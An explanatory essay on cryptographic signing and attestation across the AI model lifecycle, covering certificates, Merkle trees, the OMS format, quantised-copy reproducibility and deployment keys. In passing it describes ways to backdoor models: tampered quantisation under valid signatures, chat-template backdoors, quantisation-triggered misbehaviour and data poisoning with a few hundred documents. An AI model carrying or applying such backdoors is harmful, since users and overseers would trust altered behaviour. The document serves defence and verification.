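# Who should hold the signing keys for AI training data, models and deployments

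## What a signed attestation about an AI model says, and who takes part

An AI model reaches its users as a set of files. The largest hold the weights, the numbers that training produced. Smaller ones hold the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model works on. People copy these files from the developer to a hosting site and then to a company's own servers, often converting them into a smaller or faster version along the way. Anyone with write access to one of those machines can alter the model, and nobody would notice the change by looking through several billion numbers.

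Software publishers have long used digital signatures to address the same problem, and AI developers have begun to do the same. Every model that NVIDIA has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 carries a signature, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group that works under the standards body OASIS. The developer signs an attestation, which is a statement about an artefact. An artefact can be a dataset, a set of weights, a converted copy of those weights or the record of a deployment.

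### One model, three files

Suppose a developer called Example Lab releases a model as three files containing its weights, settings and tokenizer. The Lab first computes a hash of each file. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length (256 bits for the widely used SHA-256). The same file always gives the same hash, but even a small change to the file gives a very different one. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Some different files must share a hash, because there are more possible files than hashes, but nobody has published a way to find such a pair for SHA-256.

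The Lab writes the three hashes into a list and signs the list. For this it needs a key pair, two mathematically related numbers. The signing key stays secret, and the public key goes to anyone who wants it. If L is the list, the Lab computes a signature s, and anyone else can check it:

```
s = Sign(signing key, L)
Verify(public key, L, s) = yes or no
```

The signature scheme is secure if nobody without the signing key can produce a signature that passes verification for a new list, even after seeing the public key and thousands of earlier signatures.

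A buyer who downloads the model gets the three files, the list and the signature. The buyer's software runs Verify on the list, recomputes the three hashes from the files on disk and compares them with those in the list. The check succeeds only if the signature is valid and all three hashes match. The same check works for datasets. In *Sentry* (2025), a system for authenticating datasets and models, the user recomputes the hash and verifies the signature.

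If an intruder at the hosting site changes one byte of the weights, the recomputed hash no longer matches the list and the check fails. The intruder can put the new hash into the list, but then Verify returns "no", because the Lab signed a different list. The intruder can also make a new key pair, sign the altered list with it and present the new public key as Example Lab's. Every check then passes, because the buyer is using the intruder's public key instead of the Lab's.

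The Lab could also have signed each file separately. CoSAI advises against this because files from different versions can then be combined. A host could pair this month's weights with last month's tokenizer, and each signature would still pass. A single signature over the whole list prevents this, and a buyer who needs only some of the files can still check just those.

### From the public key to a trust anchor

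The buyer needs a reason to believe that a public key belongs to Example Lab. The standard way to provide one is a certificate, a short signed statement to the effect that the key is Example Lab's. The party that signs the certificate is the issuer. If the issuer is independent of Example Lab and checks the lab's identity before signing, it is a certificate authority (CA), which NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines as a trusted entity that issues and revokes such certificates.

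The buyer needs the issuer's public key to check the signature on a certificate. A second certificate can authenticate that key, and a third can authenticate the key used to check the second, forming a chain. In one of NIST's definitions of *certification path*, the chain begins with a certificate that the relying party (the person or firm acting on the attestation) can verify with a trust anchor, and ends with the certificate of the party whose trustworthiness is in question.

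The trust anchor is a public key or root certificate that the verifier accepts without further evidence. It may come with an operating system, or an administrator may install it by hand. It need not be a CA's certificate. In *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, an internet standard for recording signed statements, Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues also allow a pointer to an identity provider, the kind of service people use to log in to websites.

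In the example, with one intermediate certificate between the anchor and the Lab, the buyer's software makes four checks. It verifies the intermediate certificate with the anchor's key, the Lab's certificate with the intermediate key, the list with the Lab's key, and the files against the list. "Valid" therefore always means valid relative to some anchor, so two buyers with different anchors can correctly get different answers about the same file.

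### Claims and claimants

A list of hashes is about the least a developer can sign. Developers can sign any statement in the same way, and CoSAI recommends the "claimant model" for tracking who has stated what. The idea comes from software logging. The *Claimant Model* for Trillian, Google's log software, describes four roles. A claimant makes a claim. A believer acts on it, and would not have acted had the claim been false. A verifier can find out whether it is false, and an arbiter hears about false claims and can respond to them. The claimant must sign the claim, and the claim must be falsifiable.

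In Trillian's example from the web, a certificate authority (CA) claims authority to certify a particular key for a particular domain, and a browser accepts the claim. Only the domain's owner can tell whether they requested the certificate. The browser's vendor is the arbiter and can remove a misbehaving CA from the browser's list of trusted CAs.

In CoSAI's version every claim about a model has the form "X, as attested by identity A". There are three kinds:

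- An integrity claim ties the model to a hash. Example Lab's signed list is one.
- A provenance claim states that the model came out of process P with inputs I. A developer might attest that it fine-tuned a named base model on a named dataset with a given version of a training script.
- A generic property claim states that the model has property P, for instance a certain score on a benchmark.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists what the richer claims could contain. Training claims cover the dataset versions and how the developer sampled from them, the code and its configuration, the software environment, a summary of the hyperparameters (settings such as batch size and random seeds), the type of chip, and the start and end times of the run. Release claims include malware scan results, a declaration of any custom code in the package, and the permissions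 the model needs to run. All of these claims refer to the hash of one specific artefact, so nobody can pass off one model's good record as another's.

The three kinds of claim differ in how well they meet Trillian's requirement of falsifiability. Anyone who has the files can test an integrity claim in minutes. Someone with the model and the test questions can rerun a benchmark, though this takes computing time and the score may differ slightly. But an outsider who holds only the finished weights can do little to test a claim about what the training data contained, and the developer who made the claim is usually best placed to refute it. The signature is equally strong in all three cases, so its strength is no reason to trust a claim about the training data as much as an integrity claim.

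CoSAI also has no counterpart to the browser vendor. If an author turns out to have made a false claim, the consumer of the model "can reduce further trust" in that author. Each relying party therefore decides for itself whom to trust. It can set its own policy, but it also has to find out about false claims on its own.

### The parties

Six roles recur in signing schemes for AI.

| Role | What it does | Who may fill it |
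|---|---|---|
| Signer | Holds the signing key and signs the attestation | The model's developer, a firm that converted the model, an outside evaluator |
| Issuer | Vouches that a public key belongs to a named signer | The developer itself, a certificate authority, a service that certifies login identities, a hardware maker |
| Log operator | Runs a transparency log, a public append-only record of signatures or certificates | A company, a foundation, a public body |
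| Distributor | Stores the files and passes them on | A model hub such as Hugging Face or NVIDIA's NGC |
| Relying party | Acts on the attestation | A user, a buyer, a regulator |
| Auditor | Examines the attestations and records for errors and contradictions | An outside reviewer, a regulator's staff, an independent researcher |

The terminology varies. The standard by Birkholz and colleagues uses "issuer" for the party that signs the statement, which the table calls the signer. It also treats the auditor as a specialised relying party. It quotes two official definitions of "attestation", one about signed measurements stored in hardware and one about a statement that something meets specified requirements.

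Trillian notes that its model describes "roles, not actors", and in AI one organization often fills more than one role. NVIDIA signs its own models and runs the hub that distributes them. A company that downloads a model and fine-tunes it is a relying party to the original developer and a signer to its own customers. CoSAI proposes that such a company check the claims it received and include them in its own attestations.

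Much of the protection comes from having different organisations fill these roles. CoSAI argues that attackers who want to hide their involvement must compromise several parties, for example both the infrastructure that produced the model and the infrastructure that issues the signing certificates. That holds when different organisations run the two. If Example Lab trains the model, signs it, issues its own certificates and operates the only log, then one intruder with broad access inside the Lab, or one dishonest executive, can produce a false attestation and a full set of supporting records. The buyer's software would still show every check as successful.

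Splitting the roles has limits too. An independent issuer knows who Example Lab is but knows nothing about the Lab's model. It can usefully stop a stranger from signing in the Lab's name, but the Lab can still sign a false statement.

CoSAI writes that signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering the model. This is right about undetected alteration, provided that the relying party checks the signature and has the right key. A distributor can still hand out an old release with a known flaw and a valid signature, or remove the signature and hope that nobody requires one.

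### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone used this signing key on these bytes. A certificate with a sound chain also shows that an issuer vouched for the key as belonging to a certain name. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* describes signatures as a way to detect unauthorised changes, authenticate the signatory, and give the recipient evidence that can persuade a third party. The last purpose is called non-repudiation, since the signatory "cannot easily repudiate" the signature afterwards.

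A valid signature does not show that the claims in a statement are true or that the statement includes every relevant fact, as Kainan and Hershman (2026) write in *Agentic process evidence*, a proposal for signed records of what AI coding agents did. Misleading by omission is easier than making false claims. A developer could run twenty evaluations and sign only the three that went well, and every signed word would be accurate. CoSAI says consumers "can believe the information" in an attestation once the signature is valid, but in its procedure they have already decided to trust the signer by then, and their belief depends on that decision.

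If a signed claim is false, the signature shows who made it. Birkholz and colleagues say that public logs do not stop signers from being dishonest but do make them accountable, and the same is true of signatures in general. This accountability helps a regulator or a court more than a buyer who has already run the model.

A valid signature on a converted copy of a model does not show that the copy is faithful to the original. Most users who run models on their own machines use a quantised copy, in which someone, usually a third party, has rounded the weights to fewer bits to save memory. The third party can sign the copy, but Liu and Tsai (2026) explain in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest quantiser can insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the attacker can trigger later, and still produce a valid signature. The developer's signature on the original does not verify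 the conversion either. To verify it, someone has to redo the conversion and compare hashes.

A signature does not show that a model is safe, and a developer can sign a dangerous model in good faith. CoSAI concedes that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. Tan and colleagues make the same point about backdoors, which integrity checks alone cannot rule out. If the weights already contained a backdoor when the developer hashed them, they will still match the hash. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, a 2026 paper on when to let software act on an AI agent's output, accepts signed records of this kind as strong evidence of an artefact's identity and integrity and of how it was produced, but warns against reading them as proof of system safety or of human authority.

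A valid signature doesn't prove that someone with authority approved it, because anyone who can operate the key can sign with it. If a thief copies the key, no mathematical test can tell the thief's signatures from the owner's. transparency.dev's *How to design a verifiable system* describes an attacker who has stolen a phone maker's key, signs a malicious update and sends it to one targeted user. The phone accepts the update, and the manufacturer can't detect this from signatures alone. An attacker may not need the key at all. CoSAI points out that an insider could tamper with a model after training ends and before publication, in which case the developer's own release process signs the altered weights. The possibility of key theft is presumably why NIST's standard includes the word "easily", because an owner who can show that someone else had the key has at least some grounds for disowning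 a signature.

A signature also does not show who made the artefact. Anyone can download Example Lab's files and sign them with their own key, and that signature will be valid. It proves that the signer had the files.

Signatures can also become less reliable over time. Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways a verification result can mislead: a signature may fail because it has expired, although the item is sound, or it may verify although people have since found the information unreliable. The underlying cryptography may also turn out to be weak. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether any signature scheme is affected. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.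 Two of those standards are for signatures, and according to NIST, the US Secretary of Commerce approved them in August 2024. If a signature scheme is broken, anyone able to exploit the weakness can forge signatures under it. An old signature then proves little unless independent evidence shows that it existed before the break.

Everyone who uses a given signature scheme relies on the same mathematics. The rest of a signature's value depends on particular people and organisations, so anyone who sets up or judges a signing system for AI needs to ask who holds the key and who vouches for it.

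## Listing what must be signed, from training data to the running model

Example Lab's signed list covers three files as they were on the day of release. A buyer may also want to know what data the Lab trained on, what a third party did to the files afterwards, and which model is answering on a company's server. In *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, Sharif (2026) proposes a chain of five attestations that runs from the training data to each answer the model gives.

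Sharif's text is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It is one person's proposal, not a standard. Sharif posted it in March 2026 and updated it in late August. The update, version -01, was still the latest in the IETF's directory on 18 November. The examples below come from the March version, whose fields for quantised copies match those in version -01 as Liu and Tsai describe them.

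Each attestation contains a timestamp, facts about its stage, a signature and a reference to the previous attestation, normally its hash. If Example Lab rewrites its training-data attestation after a lawsuit, the new hash will not match the one in the weights attestation.

| Step | What the signer hashes | What the signer states | Who can know whether it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Every document | Number of documents, licences, screening for poisoned documents | The team that collected the data; rights holders, for their own works |
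| Weights | The weights, whole or layer by layer | Size, architecture, training run, which training data | Anyone with the files, for the hash; the developer, for the rest |
| Quantised copy | The original weights, the new file, the conversion tool | Method and size of the rounding errors | Whoever made the copy, and anyone who can repeat the conversion exactly |
| Deployment | The weights on the server | Which key will sign this server's outputs | The server's operator |
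| Each output | The answer and the prompt | Which model and deployment produced it, and when | The server's operator |

### Training data

The corpus in Sharif's example contains 15 million documents. Hashing each one with SHA-256 produces a 480-megabyte list, at 32 bytes per hash. Example Lab could sign and publish that list, but anyone checking a single document would have to download all of it, and could then test whether any other document was in the corpus. A Merkle tree avoids both problems.

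To build the tree, the Lab puts the document hashes in order and hashes them together in pairs. It then pairs up the results and hashes again, and continues until a single hash is left, called the root. The root is the only one of these hashes that goes into the attestation. For four documents with hashes a, b, c and d, where H(x, y) is the hash of x and y joined together:

```
root = H( H(a, b), H(c, d) )
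```

Suppose the Lab wants to prove that the third document was in the corpus. It sends d and H(a, b) to the checker. The checker hashes the document to get c, combines c with d, combines the result with H(a, b), and compares the outcome with the signed root. The two hashes the Lab sent are called an inclusion proof. The Lab would have to break SHA-256 to fake one for a document outside the corpus.

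Four documents need two hashes and eight need three, because each doubling of the corpus adds one level to the tree. A proof for a corpus of n documents therefore needs at most log₂(n) hashes, rounded up. For 15 million documents:

```
2^23 = 8,388,608  <  15,000,000  <  16,777,216 = 2^24
24 hashes × 32 bytes = 768 bytes
```

About 98% of the documents need all 24. The tree is slightly lopsided because 15 million is not a power of two, so the last 64 documents need only 15.

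Sharif suggests using these proofs in audits and legal disputes, because the Lab can show that one document was in the corpus without revealing the rest. The proofs may be less useful to a newspaper that suspects the Lab of training on its articles, because the Lab can't prove that an article is absent. The documents are in no particular order, so there is no place in the tree where a missing article would have been. If the Lab sorted the hashes first, it could show the two neighbours between which the missing hash would fall, but Sharif doesn't ask for this. Even proof that a hash is absent would mean little, since the corpus could contain the same article with one comma changed, which would have a different hash. The Lab also holds the only copy of the tree and decides whether to produce a proof.

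Reilly (2026) proposes in *AI Usage Compliance Records* that companies make the record earlier, when they fetch the data. The company records what it fetched, what the publisher said at the time about permitted uses, and the kind of use it intended. It collects each period's records into a Merkle tree and signs the root. A publisher can then request proofs about its own material without seeing anyone else's. But the company still writes the records, so if it leaves out a fetch, the publisher can't get a proof of it.

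The root doesn't show whether the documents are any good, so Sharif adds fields for that. In the example, one field records that the developer has licences for everything ("all_licensed": true), and another that a statistical screening flagged no poisoned documents. The licence field gives one answer for 15 million documents, each with its own legal question, and for pages scraped from the web there may be nobody who knows the answer. The screening field is easier to defend because it only records what a particular method found, but it is weak reassurance. Sharif cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise a model of any size, which in this corpus would be one document in 60,000.

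None of these fields shows that the Lab trained on this corpus and nothing else. If the Lab left a batch of pirated books off the list and trained on them anyway, the tree would still be valid. To learn of the omission, a relying party would need to hear from someone who ran the training job or had access to the machines and logs.

### Weights and the files around them

Sharif offers two methods for the weights. The developer can hash them all in a fixed order, or hash each layer and build a Merkle tree over the layers. The example model has 96 layers, so a proof for a single layer needs at most seven hashes.

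Speed is the main reason to prefer the tree. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) of Intel Labs say that hashing a 100-gigabyte model on an ordinary processor can take several minutes, and that a company checking dozens of variants a day can use up hours of computing. They propose hashing on the graphics processors that run the model, with a Merkle tree so that a change to a few layers doesn't require hashing the rest again.

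Sharif's weights attestation has a gap because it leaves out the smaller files. A chat model comes with a template made of text and code that wraps the user's message before the model processes it. Liu and Tsai cite two 2026 papers that demonstrate backdoors planted in the template, with the weights left untouched. A model altered this way would still pass a check of its weights.

Signing a list of all the files, as Example Lab did, closes that gap, and there is already a common format for doing so. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which NVIDIA uses for the models in its NGC catalogue. An OMS signature has three parts:

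- The manifest lists every file in the release with its hash. The files can include weights, settings, tokenizer and datasets.
- The signature covers the whole manifest.
- The envelope holds the manifest and the signature together with whatever the verifier needs to identify the signer's key, such as a certificate. It follows the Sigstore Bundle Format, which comes from Sigstore, an open-source signing project.

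The envelope is a separate file, so engineers call the signature "detached". The developer can sign the model without repackaging it, and software that doesn't support signatures can still load it. However, a host can remove the signature file without breaking the model.

OMS works with any kind of issuer. A developer can sign with a bare key that nobody vouches for, a certificate it issued to itself, a certificate from a company's internal system, or Sigstore, which uses a login identity instead of a long-lived key. I think this was the right choice for a file format, since few organisations would change their whole key system to sign models. But a buyer who knows only that a model was signed with OMS can't tell who, if anyone, vouches for the signer.

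To check a signature made with a certificate, the buyer gives the OMS tool the root certificate to trust, and for a Sigstore signature, the buyer specifies the expected identity and the login provider that should have confirmed it.

OMS also covers less of the lifecycle than Sharif's chain. A manifest can include a dataset's files, but it has no field for recording that the model was trained on them. When OpenSSF launched the format, Maruseac and colleagues listed training data sources, model version and hardware among the details they hoped to add later.

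Fine-tuning fits neither scheme well. Spoczynski and Melara list the parties that may each have to vouch for their own step in a typical product: the dataset provider, the base model's maker, the firm that fine-tuned it, the firm that compressed it and the operator that runs it. Each change to the weights requires new hashes and a new signature, and one signature on the final product can't show who did what. Sharif mentions fine-tuning as a stage but provides no attestation for it. A firm that fine-tunes Example Lab's model can fill in a weights attestation for the result and point to its own training data, but the draft has no field for the model it started from. Anyone who adopts the draft should add one, which would be easy.

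### Quantised copies

Sharif asks the signer of a quantised copy to record the hashes of the original weights, the new file and the conversion tool, along with the size of the rounding errors in each layer. Users want to know whether the new file is really a rounded version of the original, but the hashes can't show this because comparing two hashes doesn't measure how similar the files are.

Programmers have the same problem with compiled software, and their solution is to compile the source code again and see whether the result is identical. This works for over 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux. Liu and Tsai tested how far it works for quantised models. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. Two contained no weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. They picked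 one file from each and checked whether an outsider could find four things:

- the full-precision weights
- the version of the quantisation software
- the calibration file, if the publisher used one (it holds statistics that show which weights to round most carefully)
- the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings behind the quantisation software

None of the 198 passed, partly because GGUF has no field where publishers could record the build environment. Liu and Tsai therefore also searched the repositories' description pages. Nineteen gave the software release, but none gave the compiler, processor type or arithmetic settings. Both the weights and any calibration file did seem to be available for 148 of the 198, although Liu and Tsai accepted the parent model's weights for fine-tuned models.

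A missing record doesn't make a file impossible to reproduce, so Liu and Tsai also tried it. They chose four repositories from one publisher, all with models from the Qwen family, and took two files from each, one with roughly 4-bit weights and one with 8-bit weights. Using only what the description pages disclosed, they reproduced one of the eight files. They then supplied two settings that the pages omit:

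- The recipe gives the precision of each block of weights. The publisher had kept some blocks at higher precision than the file's label implied. An outsider can read the recipe from the header of the finished file.
- Floating-point contraction is a compiler setting that merges a multiplication and an addition into one step. The merged step rounds once instead of twice, and the tiny difference sometimes leads the software to pick another scale for a group of weights.

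With both settings, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on an x86 processor and five of eight on an Arm processor. The file that failed on both came from an older release of the software, compiled for the particular processor it ran on, and none of the six configurations Liu and Tsai tried reproduced it. Other publishers' files would probably match less often, because they say they picked a publisher that discloses more than most. Still, the result suggests that the main obstacle to reproducing files is missing documentation. For the formats most sensitive to contraction, turning it off made the outputs agree across the processors they tested, and the model's measured quality hardly changed.

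Liu and Tsai recomputed a calibration file from the same model and text, and none of its 186 entries matched the original. The typical difference was about 0.005%, yet using the new file changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights. A publisher therefore has to release the exact calibration file and sign its hash.

The quantiser's own signature doesn't rule out a backdoor, since it would be just as valid on a copy that had one. Adding the hash of Example Lab's original to the signed statement doesn't help much either, because a dishonest quantiser can copy that hash from the Lab's website.

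Sharif's error limits are a more serious attempt, because anyone with both files can recompute the errors. But legitimate copies made on different machines differ a little, and a careful attacker can keep changes within that normal range. Liu and Tsai edited the numbers that represent a single word in a small model, keeping every change below their detection threshold, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot".

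Checking a random sample of the file has a similar weakness. If an attacker changed m of a file's N blocks and the verifier recomputes k of them at random, then

```
probability of catching the change ≥ 1 − e^(−km/N)
```

A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks in this format. If 100 blocks have been altered, a verifier who recomputes about 810,000 blocks chosen at random has a 95% chance of catching at least one. The Merkle proofs for those 810,000 blocks could take up to 0.65 gigabytes. If only one block has been altered, the verifier has to recompute nearly the whole file to have the same chance of catching it.

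Liu and Tsai therefore recommend exact reproduction. The quantiser signs a statement of every input to the conversion: the original weights, recipe, calibration file, build environment, tokenizer and template. Independent parties repeat the conversion and publish signed results in a transparency log, where users can look them up. One honest party is enough to expose a false copy, as long as honest conversions all give the same result. Sharif's fields identify the conversion tool by its release and hash but omit the calibration file and build environment, so someone on another type of machine may not be able to reproduce the copy.

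Neither the error limits nor an exact repeat of the conversion would reveal an attack that starts in the original weights, because nothing goes wrong in the conversion. Researchers have built models that behave well at full precision but badly once quantised, even if no one tampers with the quantisation. Sharif lists this threat and cites a success rate of 88.7%.

A simpler option is for the developer to make the popular quantised copies itself and sign them with the same key as the original. A buyer who already trusts the developer for the original then doesn't need to trust a third party. This doesn't help with the many copies that other people make, but it could cover a large share of downloads.

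### Deployments and outputs

The deployment attestation connects a running model to a key. In Sharif's example, it contains the hash of the weights on the server, the hash of the attestation for those weights, and a public key for checking the server's outputs. The server then signs every answer. The signed data include hashes of the answer and the prompt, the hash of the weights, the time, a serial number, and a random value that prevents anyone from passing off an old answer as new.

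This protects well against tampering on the way to the user. If a reseller edits an answer, the signature check fails. If the reseller passes on an answer to a different question, the prompt hash does not match the user's prompt.

It gives much less protection against the operator. Sharif lists the threat of a provider quietly swapping an expensive model for a cheap one, but that provider also controls the key. It can attach the expensive model's hash to the cheap model's answers and have them signed. The user receives only text, so they can't check the hash against the weights. Sharif's example includes a field for a statement from the server's chip, which would add evidence from someone other than the operator. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) also relies on such statements, and describes a signed receipt for an answer as evidence that a verifier still has to assess.

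The output signature refers to its deployment only by name, although Sharif's general rule calls for including the hash of the deployment attestation. An operator could later issue a different attestation under the same name, with the same weights and key but a different chip statement, and old outputs would appear to belong to it. Including the hash would prevent this.

A missing signature is harder to interpret than a bad one, because the user may not know whether the provider signs its answers. Flores, in another individual draft, borrows a solution from email. Each provider declares, in a public register and in a record under its own domain name, whether it signs every response. An unsigned answer from a provider that declares it signs every response is then a warning sign.

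### Issuers that nobody has identified

Four of the five attestations in Sharif's examples have an issuer field, with the values "training-pipeline-ca", "model-signing-ca", "quantization-ca" and "deployment-ca". Sharif doesn't say who runs any of these issuers. Each could just as well be a program in Example Lab's own data centre as the independent certificate authority that "CA" suggests. If all four are the Lab's own programs, the Lab is vouching for itself at every step, and the chain mainly shows that its statements are consistent with each other.

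Sharif proposes three tiers of keys: a root key for the provider, keys beneath it that sign the weights and deployment attestations, and short-lived keys that sign outputs. Sharif doesn't assign the training-data or quantisation attestation to any tier. This may be an oversight, but it leaves a verifier with no rule for which key should have signed either one.

Giving both jobs to the provider's keys would work for a company that trains, converts and serves its own model, but not for a model whose weights anyone can download. The person who quantised it may have no connection with Example Lab, and a cloud company that runs it knows what is on its servers, while the Lab does not. If the Lab's key signs their attestations, the Lab is vouching for work it never saw. If they sign with their own keys, the buyer needs a separate reason to trust each one.

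## When the developer issues and holds its own keys

In the simplest arrangement, Example Lab runs all the issuers in Sharif's chain. It generates its own key pairs, keeps the private keys and tells buyers which public keys are its own, and no outsider checks this. A distributor can do the same for the models it hosts, so the term "developer-run issuer" covers distributors too.

### Three ways to publish a key

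The Lab can publish a bare public key, which is a text file containing only the key, with no name or expiry date. Red Hat's customers, for example, can download a key file from its customer portal and use it to check a packaged version of Granite 3.1, a model from Red Hat's parent company, IBM. They know the key is Red Hat's only because of where they got it, and if Red Hat changes the key, they all have to fetch the new one.

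A private root certificate saves them that trouble. The Lab creates a root key and uses it to sign certificates for its everyday keys. Buyers install the root certificate once, as their trust anchor, and their software then accepts any new key whose certificate leads back to it. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* has users download a root certificate from NVIDIA's GitHub page and install it to verify "skills", which are folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents.

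The Lab can also put a key set file (JWKS) on its website, at a fixed address where software can fetch it without human help. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures Directory*, give an example, which looks like this with some fields left out and the long values shortened:

```
{ "keys": [ {
    "kid": "NFcWBst6...",
    "x":   "JrQLj5P_...",
    "nbf": 1712793600,
    "exp": 1715385600 } ] }
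```

The "x" field holds the public key, and "kid" is an identifier computed by hashing that key. The other two fields give the start and end of the key's validity in seconds since 1970, here 11 April and 11 May 2024.

OpenAI publishes such a file for its browsing agent. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, the agent's requests to websites carry signatures, and Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel, which host or protect websites, check the signatures automatically.

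Fetching the key set file establishes only that the host at that address served those keys at that moment, according to *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), a later draft by Meunier and Major for an IETF working group. The operator may be dishonest, or may not be the company the reader has in mind. Anyone can register a domain that looks like Example Lab's and publish a valid key set file there.

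The advantage of using the web address as the identity is that buyers' software will still recognise the Lab after it adds a new key to the file and later drops the old one. If the Lab identified itself by a bare key, it would have a new identity each time it changed the key.

Software that stores keys also has to record which address each one came from. If it looks keys up by identifier alone, an attacker can publish a key at their own address, wait for the software to store it, and then sign a message that gives Example Lab's address as its source. The software finds the attacker's key in its store, confirms that the signature is valid, and attributes the message to the Lab. Meunier and Major point out that the Lab could neither notice nor stop this, because the software never fetches the Lab's own file.

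### Sharif's three tiers of keys

A provider that signs every answer needs a key on each server, and those servers are much more exposed than a vault. Sharif therefore gives each of the three tiers its own lifetime.

| Key | Lifetime | What the provider signs with it | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider root key | Years | The model keys | Forge the whole chain |
| Model key, one per model family | Months | Weights and deployment attestations | Pass off altered weights, or a server of the thief's own, as the provider's |
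| Inference key, one per deployment | Days to weeks | Answers to users | Fake answers from that deployment |

The provider keeps the root key in a hardware security module (HSM), a device that signs on request and is built never to reveal the key. It needs the root key only when it creates a model key, so it can make access slow and require several people to be present. The inference key has to be available all day, which makes it the easiest to steal, but a thief can do the least with it and for the shortest time.

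The provider holds the keys at all three tiers. The tiers limit the damage if a key is stolen, but they don't give the buyer an independent check on anything the provider signs.

The March version of the draft also has a gap in how users check answers. The user's software fetches the key set file from the provider's website, finds the inference key in it and verifies the signature, but never checks that the inference key traces back to the root key. An intruder who can edit that file can therefore add their own key and sign fake answers with it, and the HSM does not prevent this. Sharif has a longer procedure for auditors, which follows the attestations back to the training data, but it doesn't check that the provider signed the model key with the root key. The root key is also published in a key set file, so a new user has to trust the provider's website for that too.

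This would be easy to fix. The deployment attestation already contains the inference key, so a buyer who has stored the root key could require a valid chain from the root to that attestation before accepting any answer.

### Checking a model from NVIDIA's catalogue

NVIDIA, which has signed every model it publishes since March 2025, is the clearest example of this arrangement for model files. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, it signs each one just before publishing it in the NGC catalogue. A second guide, NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, explains how to check a signature, using Llama 3.1 70B as its example:

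1. Find out which version of the model is in use. NVIDIA packages models with the software that runs them, and a file inside the package gives the version, in this case "bf16-tool-calling-fix".
2. Download that version's files from the catalogue.
3. Download the detached signature.
4. Download NVIDIA's certificate from an NVIDIA web address.
5. Run the OMS verification tool on the model, the signature and the certificate. If anything doesn't match, the tool stops with an error.

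The user has to do all this by hand. NVIDIA's software automatically compares the downloaded files with stored hashes, but this is a separate check. The catalogue also shows a "Signed" badge next to models such as Llama 3.1, but a user who relies on the badge alone is trusting a web page and has not verified the signature.

The user's computer downloads the certificate in step 4 over an ordinary secure web connection, which it accepts because a public certificate authority has vouched that the server belongs to NVIDIA. A first-time user therefore depends on the web's certificate authorities and on the security of NVIDIA's server. An attacker can replace the certificate by breaking into that server, or by tricking a certificate authority into issuing a false web certificate and then intercepting the user's traffic. If the attacker can also replace the model and its signature, the tool will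 report success.

For someone who downloads everything at once, the signature therefore adds little protection beyond what the web connection provides. It is more useful later, when a company copies the model to fifty machines and checks each copy, or gets the next release from a mirror site and checks it against the certificate it saved last year.

Users also have to trust the verification tool, since a fake one could report success for any file. NVIDIA recommends checking the tool's own hash when installing it.

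NVIDIA's signature on Meta's Llama 3.1 shows that NVIDIA published these files. The files may differ from what Meta released, and the words "tool-calling-fix" suggest a change. If a file was altered on its way from Meta to NVIDIA, NVIDIA will have signed the altered file. Red Hat's signature on IBM's Granite has the same limitation. A distributor's signature may be enough for a customer with a support contract, but a buyer who wants Meta to vouch for what it trained needs a signature from Meta.

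### Showing different keys to different people

A web server can send different files to different visitors. Suppose Example Lab's server sends key B to one buyer and key A to everyone else. The buyer then downloads an altered model with a valid signature under key B. Everyone's checks pass, so nobody has reason to suspect a problem. An intruder on the web server could do this, and so could the Lab itself, for instance under a secret court order.

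One defence is pinning, in which the buyer's software stores the first key it receives and raises an alarm if the key changes. This fails if the first key was already false. It also raises an alarm whenever the Lab replaces a key for ordinary reasons, and people soon learn to ignore the alarms. Pinning the root certificate instead avoids these false alarms, because new keys still lead back to the same root. This protects against an intruder who controls only the web server, but not against the Lab, which can use its root key to sign a certificate for key B.

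First-time users need a reference to compare a developer's certificates with. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* lists the fingerprints, or hashes, of the three certificates users should see when they check Granite 5.0 or later. IBM gets these certificates through DigiCert, an outside certificate authority, but a developer that issues its own could publish fingerprints in the same way. The fingerprints help as long as whoever tampered with the model can't also edit the page that lists them.

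A developer can also publish its keys in several places, and sometimes other people publish copies without being asked. *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures*, by the security firm Castle, reproduces OpenAI's key set file, and engineers at the ticket seller SeatGeek put a key from OpenAI's file into their test code. The key identifiers match, which is modest evidence that OpenAI gave both companies the same key, though neither company was checking for this. The key in Castle's copy expired in August 2025.

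*The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026) makes the comparison automatic. A separate organisation, the registrar, signs a register of every provider's keys, and each provider publishes a hash of its own keys in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of domain names. The user's software rejects a provider's keys in the register if they don't match the hash. A forger would need both the registrar's signing key and control of the provider's domain. A provider would need the registrar to sign a separate register to give one customer a different key. Flores also requires users to get the registrar's public key from somewhere other than the register, since a forged register could include a forged key.

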